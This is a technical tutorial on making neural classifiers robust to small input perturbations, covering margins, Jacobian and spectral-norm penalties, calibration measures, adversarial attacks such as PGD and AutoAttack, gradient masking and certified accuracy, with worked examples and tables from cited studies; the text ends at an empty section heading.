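# Making neural classifiers less sensitive to small input changes: Jacobian penalties, spectral constraints and margin-aware calibration

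## What makes a classifier's decisions sensitive, and how this is measured

A neural classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns an input such as an image to one class from a fixed list. Many neural classifiers do well on ordinary inputs, yet a change too small for a person to notice can alter the class they return. Biggio and colleagues showed this weakness in 2013 for support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found it independently in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, notes that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. The problem therefore concerns the worst small change to an input. Most remedies penalise the rate at which a network's outputs change with its input, constrain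 its weights, or take account of the gap between the scores of the top two classes.

### Logits, margins and slopes

A network with K classes computes K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, normally 1. The network's confidence is the probability of the predicted class. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't change which class is predicted.

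The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. If the true class is unknown, the predicted class takes its place. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. An input's boundary distance is the length of the smallest change to it that alters the predicted class. The margin is measured in logits, while the boundary distance is measured in the units of the input. A large margin means a large distance only if the logits change slowly between the input and the boundary.

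The input-output Jacobian J(x) gives the rate at which the logits change at an input x. It is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input component, with one row per class. When the input moves by a small vector δ, the logits move from z(x) to roughly z(x) + J(x)δ. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, start from this approximation, which omits terms of second order and higher in δ and is reasonable only while δ stays small.

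Two norms reduce such a matrix to a single number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the ten-by-ten identity matrix, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is √10, about 3.16, because the Frobenius norm combines the response in all ten directions. The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm, so a small Frobenius norm guarantees a small spectral norm.

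Both describe the slope at one input, while the Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. It is the smallest number L such that ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair x and x′. When distances are Euclidean, L equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. For a single linear layer, whose slope is the same everywhere, this is the spectral norm of the weight matrix.

### Boundary distance as margin over slope

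Take an input x with predicted class i, pick a rival class j, and write g(x) = zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x). The boundary between the two classes lies where g is zero. Near x,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

so a change δ reaches the boundary when ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x). A step of length ‖δ‖ can lower g by at most ‖∇g(x)‖ ‖δ‖, and it does so when it points straight against the gradient. The shortest step to the boundary therefore has length

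d ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖ = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ‖

The smallest value of d over all rival classes estimates the distance to the decision boundary. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, give the formula in this form and credit it to DeepFool, an earlier attack that searches for the nearest boundary. The nearest rival is not always the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a rival trailing by 3 with a slope of 10 is at distance 0.3, while one trailing by 2 with a slope of 5 is at distance 0.4.

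A method can thus try to raise the margin (the numerator) or lower the gradient's length (the denominator). An example with two inputs shows why it must account for both. Let the first logit be g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and fix the second at zero. At the point (1, 1) the margin is 2. The gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, so the boundary distance is 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.68). The confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

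Halving both logits reduces the margin to 1 and the gradient norm to 2.5, so the distance is still 1/2.5 = 0.4, but the confidence drops to 0.73. Multiplying the original logits by ten gives a margin of 20, a gradient norm of 50, the same distance of 0.4, and a confidence of 1 to eight decimal places. The scale factor cancels when the margin is divided by the gradient norm, so rescaling all the logits changes the confidence but not the distance to the boundary. A training method that enlarges margins only by inflating the logits therefore doesn't make the network more robust, and neither does a gradient penalty that the network satisfies only by shrinking them.

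The estimate is exact in this example because g is linear, but it can be far off when the function is curved. Suppose the logit difference along a line is 1 − t² and the input is at t = 0.1. The margin is 0.99 and the slope has magnitude 0.2, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 4.95. The true distance is 0.9, because the slope steepens as t grows and the estimate uses only the slope at the input.

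Brau and colleagues show the same effect in real networks by plotting the margin in a plane around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56, a deep convolutional network, has a margin of 10.2 at the image and loses all of it within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average fall of roughly 146 logits per unit of distance. Their second network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction, so its margin guarantees that no change shorter than about 0.24 alters the prediction. This guaranteed radius is the margin divided by √2, so the margin must be about 0.34, some thirty times smaller than the ResNet's. The second network's decision boundary must still be farther from this image, because 0.07 is an upper limit on the ResNet's boundary distance and 0.24 is a lower limit on the second network's. The example illustrates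 the mechanism, but a single image can't show how large the difference is on average.

### Measuring confidence

Since rescaling moves confidence freely, confidence needs measures of its own. A classifier has perfect calibration if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence p, exactly the fraction p is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the N test predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with weights equal to the group sizes:

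ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A group of 100 predictions with confidence 0.88, of which 70 are right, contributes a gap of 0.18 between confidence and accuracy. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the predictions.

The Brier score is calculated without groups. For each input, it adds up the squared differences between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) over all classes, and then averages these sums over inputs. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. In the two-input example, the original classifier scores 0.03 if its prediction is right and 1.55 if it is wrong; halving the logits changes these scores to 0.14 and 1.07. Unlike the Brier score, ECE can be perfect for a useless classifier. On a test set split evenly between two classes, a model that always states 50% and is right half the time has an ECE of zero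 but a Brier score of 0.5.

Temperature scaling can improve both figures by changing a single temperature, without altering any decision. Good calibration on ordinary inputs is therefore not evidence that the decision boundary is far from them.

### Budgets and three kinds of accuracy

Robustness is defined relative to a limit on the size of the input change. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to ε, while an ℓ∞ budget lets every component change at once, each by at most ε. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 equals eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

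The same numerical budget allows much larger changes in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 budget of 36/255 used in much of the literature on proofs. The margin-over-slope estimate also depends on the norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, the margin is divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, so the distance in the two-input example is 2/(3 + 4), or about 0.29, instead of 0.4.

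Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute it for a network of useful size. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore use two substitutes.

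- Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack.
- Certified robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof of stability within the budget exists.

The word "correctly" matters in the second definition because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

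### Attacks, and training against them

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes the loss gradient (the derivative of the training loss with respect to the input) and moves every input component by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the two-input example, FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves (1, 1) to (0.7, 0.7), where g is −0.1 and the class flips. With ε = 0.25 it reaches only (0.75, 0.75), where g is 0.25 and the class stays the same.

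Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size, so it can follow a curved loss surface more accurately than a single step can. After each step, it projects the result back into the allowed region. Because of work by Madry and colleagues, "robust accuracy" usually means accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed step size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such figures depend heavily on how the tester configures the attack. The choice of attack matters too. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one training method whose CIFAR-10 networks score 51.31% under PGD with fifty steps and 42.43% under the stronger AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255.

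AutoAttack is the test that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together to take such choices out of the tester's hands. It runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any one of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD that maximises the usual cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step size, starting at twice the budget and halving it when progress stalls;
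- the same procedure on a different loss, a ratio of logit differences;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, looking only at the network's scores.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack, their ensemble of attacks, as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It still has that role. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

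Attacks are also used in training. Adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the highest loss attainable within the budget, averaged over the training inputs. An attack is used to estimate that loss, but it may not find the maximum, so training can minimise something lower than the true worst case. A weak attack can make training fail. With FGSM as the training attack and a budget of 4/255, networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, their clean accuracy was still 84.89%, but their accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%.

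### How rescaled logits can fool an attack

Gradient masking is a defence's apparent success that comes from making gradients useless to the attack and not from moving the boundary away. The rescaling argument shows how easily it arises. If class i is the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

(pᵢ − 1)∇zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ∇zⱼ

When the confidence pᵢ is close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to zero. In the two-input example with logits ten times larger, the confidence differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero and neither FGSM nor PGD takes a step, even though the boundary is still 0.4 away.

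Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The model's clean accuracy was 81.30%. The cross-entropy attack reduced it only to 79.67%, while the full ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. In a separate test, they divided the model's logits by a constant, which does not change its decisions, and ordinary PGD began to work. The second loss in AutoAttack avoids this problem by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which cancels any factor common to all the logits. On another defence, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the attack using this second loss.

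Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that small networks trained on voting data often put all their confidence in one of two classes and can have zero gradients, which it attributes to the limits of floating-point numbers.

In text classification, the effect extends to attacks that swap words. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) lowered the temperature of a language model already trained to classify film reviews, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, because temperature doesn't change which class scores highest. Accuracy under one word-level attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, because the attack selects words by how much they change the model's confidence, which was now almost constant. The model's decisions were no better than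 before, so a robustness claim based on one attack deserves little trust until someone has repeated the test at other temperatures.

### Why attacks flatter a network and certificates do it less than justice

An attack searches for adversarial examples near an input and can miss ones that exist. Empirical robust accuracy includes the inputs where this happens, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, even without gradient masking.

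Certificates underestimate robustness. A proof based on the Lipschitz constant assumes that the margin falls all the way to the boundary at the steepest rate found anywhere in the input space, but the slope near a given input is usually gentler. The constant is usually an overestimate too, because the easy way to bound it is to multiply the constants of the separate layers. This assumes that the change one layer amplifies most is also, once it reaches the next layer, the change that layer amplifies most. As a result, many stable inputs can't be certified, and certified accuracy counts them as failures.

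Measuring both quantities on the same network shows how much they differ. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both at three perturbation budgets on a Lipschitz-bounded network with 81.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) measured both at one budget on a Lipschitz-bounded relative of the vision transformer with 71.8% clean accuracy.

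| Network | ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| Lai and colleagues | 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| Lai and colleagues | 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |
| Menon and colleagues | 36/255 | 63.2% | 65.0% | 1.8 |

True robust accuracy on these test images lies between the two figures in each row, and the gap between them widens as the budget grows. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same pattern for networks that label every pixel of an image. It attributes the pattern partly to Lipschitz bounds that are tight only at small budgets and partly to attacks that overestimate robustness.

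The ranges are still enough to compare some networks. At 36/255, the first network's proved minimum of 69.9% is higher than the second's 65.0% accuracy under attack, so the first is more robust on this test, whatever the exact values are. When two ranges overlap, they don't show which network is more robust, and comparing one network's certified score with another's score under attack can rank them in the wrong order.

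## Penalising the input-output Jacobian

The boundary distance is roughly a margin divided by a slope, and the slopes all come from the rows of the input-output Jacobian. Penalising the size of that matrix during training is therefore a direct way to try to move decision boundaries away from the training inputs. Hoffman and colleagues minimise

classification loss + (λ/2) · average of ‖J(x)‖_F² over the training batch

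where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear classifier the Jacobian is the weight matrix itself, so this is the same as weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In a deep network the two differ, because the slope at an input depends on how the layers combine there as well as on the size of the weights.

The idea goes back to 1991, when Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation to improve accuracy on new data. They penalised the squared loss gradient, which covers only the one combination of logits that enters the loss. In 2014 Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the full Jacobian as a defence against adversarial examples, but they thought this would take too much computation and penalised each layer's Jacobian instead. Sokolić and colleagues implemented the full penalty in 2017, but the computation grew with the number of classes, so they penalised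 layers separately for tasks with many classes. In the same year, Varga and colleagues avoided that growth with the random-projection method that Hoffman and colleagues also use. In 2018 Jakubovitz and Giryes used the full penalty to defend against attacks, applying it after ordinary training had finished, and gave a bound to explain why it might work.

### A bound on the distance, to first order

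The bound starts from the estimate d ≈ (zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ‖, minimised over the rival classes j. The two gradients are rows i and j of the Jacobian. For any two vectors, ‖a − b‖² is at most 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of all the rows. Hence

‖∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ‖² ≤ 2(‖∇zᵢ‖² + ‖∇zⱼ‖²) ≤ 2‖J(x)‖_F²

and, taking square roots and dividing,

d ≥ margin / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖_F)

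In the earlier two-input example, g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the margin at (1, 1) is 2. Suppose the two logits are g/2 and −g/2. The rows of the Jacobian are then (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), its Frobenius norm is √12.5, and the bound is 2/√25 = 0.4, which equals the true distance. If the logits are g and 0 instead, the probabilities and decisions stay the same, but the Frobenius norm rises to 5 and the bound falls to 0.28. The penalty therefore favours networks that split a difference evenly between two logits.

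The inequality bounds only the first-order estimate of the distance. If the slope steepens away from the input, the true distance can be smaller than both the estimate and the bound. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured such steepening on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In an undefended network, the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian was 0.14 at the original test images and 0.188 after the DeepFool attack had pushed those images over the boundary. With the penalty, the norms were 0.032 and 0.055. The penalty lowered both norms, but the relative increase between the original and attacked images grew from 34% to about 72%. A small Jacobian at an input therefore does not guarantee that the network is insensitive to changes throughout the surrounding region.

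### Estimating the norm with one random vector

Software for training networks can differentiate a single number with respect to every input component in one backward pass. The Jacobian has one row per class, so computing it exactly takes C backward passes for C classes: ten for MNIST and a thousand for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Hoffman and colleagues replace these passes with a random estimate:

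1. For each image in the batch, draw C numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a unit vector v that points in a random direction in the space of logits.
2. Form the weighted sum of logits v·z for each image, and add these sums over the batch.
3. Run one backward pass from this total to the inputs. Since no image's logits depend on another image, the pass yields the vector vJ separately for each one.
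4. Square the length of vJ, multiply by C, and average over the batch.
5. Multiply the average by λ/2, add it to the classification loss, and differentiate the sum with respect to the weights.

The factor C is necessary because a random unit vector's squared length is, on average, split evenly over C directions, so the average of ‖vJ‖² is only ‖J‖_F²/C. In the two-input example with logits ±g/2, a unit vector at angle θ gives an estimate of 12.5(1 − sin 2θ). This ranges from 0 to 25, but its average over all angles is the correct value, 12.5.

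Hoffman and colleagues include the factor C in their derivation and published algorithm, but omit it from the formula for the sampled estimate (their equation 8). For the same λ, implementing that formula as printed makes the penalty ten times too weak on MNIST and a thousand times too weak on ImageNet.

An estimate from a single draw is noisy. Its variance divided by the square of its mean is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) for any network. For ten classes this bound is 1.5, so the typical error for one image can be about 1.2 times the true value. Errors for different images are independent, so averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar Jacobian norms reduces the error to about 12%. In the MNIST experiments, training with one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty. It took about 1.3 times as long as training without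 the penalty. The largest increase Hoffman and colleagues observed was a factor of about 2, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### Digits, small photographs and ImageNet

The main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. An appendix reports the same experiments on CIFAR-10, using another small convolutional network and the same λ of 0.01 without further tuning. The comparison includes weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

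| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

On MNIST the penalty cut the Jacobian norm thirtyfold without reducing clean accuracy, although weight decay alone cut it sevenfold. On CIFAR-10 the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points relative to the unregularised network, and combining all three methods gave accuracy 2.1 points lower than dropout alone. Dropout produced both the best accuracy and the largest Jacobian norm in that experiment, so good clean accuracy does not require a small Jacobian at the test images.

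A network can reduce the Jacobian norm by shrinking its logits, so the smaller norm alone can't establish that the boundaries have moved outwards, although Hoffman and colleagues take it as a sign that they have. Suppose the two-input example has logits ±sg/2 and a single training point (1, 1), and training can change only the common scale s. At λ = 0.01 the total loss is lowest at s ≈ 1.24, where the Jacobian norm is 4.4 and the confidence is 0.92. At λ = 0.1 the best scale is 0.46, the norm is 1.6 and the confidence is 0.71. The boundary is 0.4 from the training point in both cases.

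Attacks provide better evidence. The strongest in the comparison was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a function of the logits to find the shortest Euclidean change that alters the class. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with the penalty withstood this attack and random noise better than networks trained without it. Hoffman and colleagues could usually double the distance at which an attack succeeded without losing much clean accuracy. The gain is real but far smaller than the drop in the Jacobian norm might suggest.

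Some of the measurements may be unreliable. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results under PGD on CIFAR-10, and Hoffman and colleagues suspect that PGD overestimated the distance to the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack, whose settings they had not tuned, failed on some images for the ResNet-18. All these tests also predate AutoAttack. Saturated confidence seems unlikely to have masked the gradients, since the penalty pushes logits down, but other weaknesses in an attack could still make the defence look stronger than it is.

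The ImageNet experiment provides more limited evidence. Hoffman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 once at each of four penalty strengths, from zero to 0.001, and call the results preliminary. Accuracy under PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks improved with the penalty. Resistance to random noise did not visibly improve, perhaps because the unpenalised network already tolerated noise well. The experiment also shows that the estimator is practical with a thousand classes, where the exact calculation would require too much computation.

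The penalty improved ordinary generalisation only modestly. With ten training images per digit, MNIST accuracy was 83.3% without regularisation, 84.5% with the Jacobian penalty and 86.3% with all three methods combined. Networks trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, scored 80.4% without regularisation, 81.3% with the penalty and 83.3% with weight decay.

### The comparison with adversarial training

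Hoffman and colleagues also report that the Jacobian penalty alone beats adversarial training on MNIST, but their version of adversarial training was weak. They altered each training image with a single FGSM step whose amplitude they drew at random between 0 and 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The largest such step is about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, while the PGD attack in the test could move each pixel by up to 32 levels, more than twelve times as far. Even the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about three times the largest amplitude used in training. The result therefore doesn't show that a Jacobian penalty can replace adversarial training that uses a multi-step attack at the test budget.

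Jakubovitz and Giryes make a similar claim, with a similar weakness. They measured robustness as the length of the DeepFool perturbation divided by the length of the image, averaged over the test set, so a larger value means the network is harder to fool.

| Training | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST relative distance | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
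| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| Both | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

On CIFAR-10 their adversarial training left the network almost exactly as fragile as it was with no defence, so beating it proves little. On MNIST, filling half of each batch with DeepFool examples reduced the relative distance to 0.187, below the undefended network's 0.207. The last row is more useful, because it shows that combining the penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a distance about five times that of the undefended network and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. Hoffman and colleagues found that the two defences together did better than either alone on MNIST, which supports combining them more than it supports choosing the penalty.

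Applying the penalty from the start of training gives most of the gain that comes from adding it in a second phase. On MNIST, applying it from the start gave 98.35% clean accuracy and a relative distance of 0.329, compared with 98.44% and 0.342 for the second phase. The practical advantage of a second phase is that it works on a network that has already been trained.

The penalty also protects against some kinds of change better than others. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested JSMA, an attack that alters one influential pixel at a time, and on MNIST a penalty on the loss gradient defended against it better than the Jacobian penalty did. They attribute this to the choice of norm. Changing n pixels by A each gives a Euclidean length of √n·A, so a defence based on Euclidean distance works best against small changes spread over many pixels, whereas JSMA minimises n without limiting A.

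### Why the best Jacobian is not zero

Jakubovitz and Giryes found that raising λ improved robustness only up to a point. (Their λ multiplies the norm instead of its square, so the values aren't comparable with those above.) On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the relative distance from 0.0342 to 0.0483 and lowered clean accuracy from 89.16% to 86.30%. At λ = 5, the distance fell back to 0.0460 and accuracy dropped to 81.46%. On MNIST, raising λ above 0.1 lowered accuracy without increasing the distance.

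Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that forcing the Jacobian to zero destroys a network's ability to represent the task and severely harms its performance, and they report experiments consistent with this. A network built from linear layers and piecewise-linear activations divides the input space into regions, and within each region its logits are z(x) = Jx + b for some fixed matrix J and offset b. If J is zero, only the offset remains, so the network gives the same logits for every input in that region. Weight decay keeps the offsets small, so the network needs a non-zero Jacobian to obtain a decent margin.

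A continuous network whose slope is zero everywhere has the same logits everywhere, so it assigns every input to one class. A network could have zero slope at the training inputs alone, but then it must change faster between them. If two inputs of different classes lie a distance D apart and the logit difference is +m at one and −m at the other, the logit difference has an average slope of magnitude 2m/D along the line between them. No penalty can lower that average without reducing the margins or misclassifying one of the inputs. If the margins stay fixed, a penalty at the training inputs can only affect where along the line the slope is steep.

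The direction of the Jacobian matters as well as its size. Walker and colleagues prove that, when the Jacobian and offset have a limited total size, the lowest training loss comes from a Jacobian whose rows are all multiples of the input. The theorem assumes data so sparse that the network can change its loss on each training example independently. An example without an offset shows why the rows align with the input. If the logit difference is w·x, with w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 1), the difference is 7 and the slope is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 1.4. Replacing w by (3.5, 3.5) removes the part of w at right angles to x, which added to the slope but contributed nothing to the difference at x. The difference stays at 7, the slope falls to 4.95, and the distance rises to 1.414.

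Penalising the Jacobian's Frobenius norm removes such wasted components, and Walker and colleagues base their proposed training method, GrokAlign, on this. They compared GrokAlign with other methods on speed of learning, not resistance to attack. On an MNIST task in which test accuracy lags far behind training accuracy, GrokAlign reduced the average time to reach the target from 2,070 passes through the data to 329.

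### Penalising only the steepest direction

A worst-case attacker needs only the steepest direction, which makes the spectral norm a more exact target than the Frobenius norm. It also gives a bound at least as good. The difference between rows i and j of J is the product of J with a vector that has +1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the product's length is at most √2 times the spectral norm. The first-order bound therefore becomes

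d ≥ margin / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖₂)

With ten classes, this can be up to √10 (about 3.2) times as large as the Frobenius version. It has the same form as the certified radius of a Lipschitz-bounded network, but it uses the slope at one input, whereas a certificate requires a bound on the slope at every input.

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, penalise the Jacobian's spectral norm, which they estimate by power iteration. They take a random input direction v, compute u = Jv, then compute Jᵀu, and repeat. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that J stretches most, and the amount of stretching approaches the largest singular value. Neither product requires computing the full Jacobian. For a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, they compute Jv by passing v forward through the layers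 with the bias terms removed and each unit kept on or off as it was for the original image. A similar backward pass gives Jᵀu. One round was accurate enough in practice, and the method was about a hundred times faster than calculating the norm exactly.

Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using the mean and variance of the whole batch, complicates the penalty because it makes each image's logits depend on the other images in the batch. Johansson and colleagues hold the batch's mean and variance fixed while they calculate the penalty.

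The experiments covered four kinds of regularisation on CIFAR-10 and two MNIST-format datasets, KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The third penalty in the table acts on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and the product of these norms is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the Jacobian.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
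| Spectral norm of Jacobian | 90.20% | 96.61% | 91.10% |
| Frobenius norm of Jacobian | 90.21% | 96.39% | 91.00% |
| Spectral norms of weights | 89.37% | 95.72% | 90.66% |
| Weight decay | 89.94% | 95.58% | 90.64% |
| None | 88.59% | 94.36% | 90.35% |

Both Jacobian penalties gave better clean accuracy than the penalty on the weight matrices, and the choice between the Jacobian's two norms made little difference. The exact spectral penalty was the most robust under PGD and a related attack on KMNIST, but other methods were more robust elsewhere. The spectral norm is preferable in theory because it gives a tighter bound, but these results only weakly support preferring it in practice.

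Johansson and colleagues also question Hoffman and colleagues' explanation that larger decision regions make networks robust. They sampled points on spheres of growing radius around each test image and recorded the radius at which a sampled point changed class. By this measure, networks trained with weight decay had large regions on KMNIST but resisted attacks poorly. Johansson and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss around an image also matters, because a smooth loss with large gradients makes an attacker's search easy.

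Another, simpler explanation is that random directions in a space of 784 pixels seldom point towards the nearest boundary, so the sampled radius can be far larger than the boundary distance. A network whose true boundary distance exceeds the budget can't be fooled within it, whatever its loss looks like. The experiment is evidence against judging robustness from random samples or random cross-sections, but not against the connection between robustness and boundary distance.

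### Penalties on each layer, and on language models

Gu and Rigazio's cheaper alternative, a penalty on each layer separately, has returned in a recent form. In one layer with weight matrix W and activation function φ, the derivative of output i is φ′(aᵢ) times row i of W, where aᵢ is the value that enters the activation. The layer's squared Frobenius norm is therefore

Σᵢ φ′(aᵢ)² · ‖Wᵢ‖²

*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) averages this quantity over the layers and adds the average to the loss. The calculation needs neither random vectors nor a backward pass to the input. A unit whose activation function is nearly flat at its current input adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas weight decay penalises its weights in full.

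The drawback is that requiring a small Jacobian in every layer is stricter than requiring one for the whole network, where one layer can compensate for another. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier work in which layer-wise penalties reduced clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. Jakubovitz and Giryes found a related problem when they penalised the Jacobian from the input to an intermediate layer. On MNIST, the relative DeepFool distance was 0.342 with the penalty on the final logits, but fell to 0.282 with the penalty one layer earlier and 0.232 two layers earlier. This happened because the later, unpenalised layers could make the network's overall Jacobian large again.

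Martnishn tested DREG on small fully connected networks in 960 training runs, using eight datasets, four activation functions and six kinds of regularisation, with five random seeds for each combination. Average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation of the weights and 76.27% with no regularisation. DREG's lead over no regularisation was statistically significant, but its leads over dropout and spectral normalisation were not (p = 0.19 and 0.18). Martnishn concludes that methods acting on each layer separately stand out from the rest, which is hard to reconcile with dropout's second place overall. The study's noisy conditions included wrong training labels and random noise in heart recordings but no adversarial attacks, so DREG's value as a defence against such attacks is unknown.

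Language models take discrete tokens (words or parts of words) as input, and these can't be changed by a small amount. In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), Jukić and Šnajder got around this by differentiating with respect to the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its tokens. Their method, JacHess, penalises the Jacobian of each layer's representations with respect to those embeddings. It uses the same kind of random estimate as Hoffman and colleagues, but doesn't rescale the random vectors. A vector of m standard normal numbers has an average squared length of m, so the estimate doesn't need a separate factor for the number of outputs.

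JacHess also penalises the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the slope changes. This addresses the weakness of the first-order bound, at least near the inputs where training applies the penalty. Each output has its own Hessian, and an intermediate layer has too many outputs to treat them all, so Jukić and Šnajder penalise a random selection. Neither the Jacobian nor the Hessian penalty needs labels, so the researchers could alternate between ordinary training on labelled text and training with only the penalties on unlabelled text, which improved results further.

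They tested the method on OPT models and Llama 2, using GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. Average scores rose by 2 to 4.5 points, and the models' confidence became better calibrated. Jukić and Šnajder also tested robustness to perturbed embeddings and corrupted tokens. But replacing a word can move an embedding a long way, so a small Jacobian near the original embedding does not guarantee robustness to word-swapping attacks.

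## Penalising the loss gradient on ImageNet

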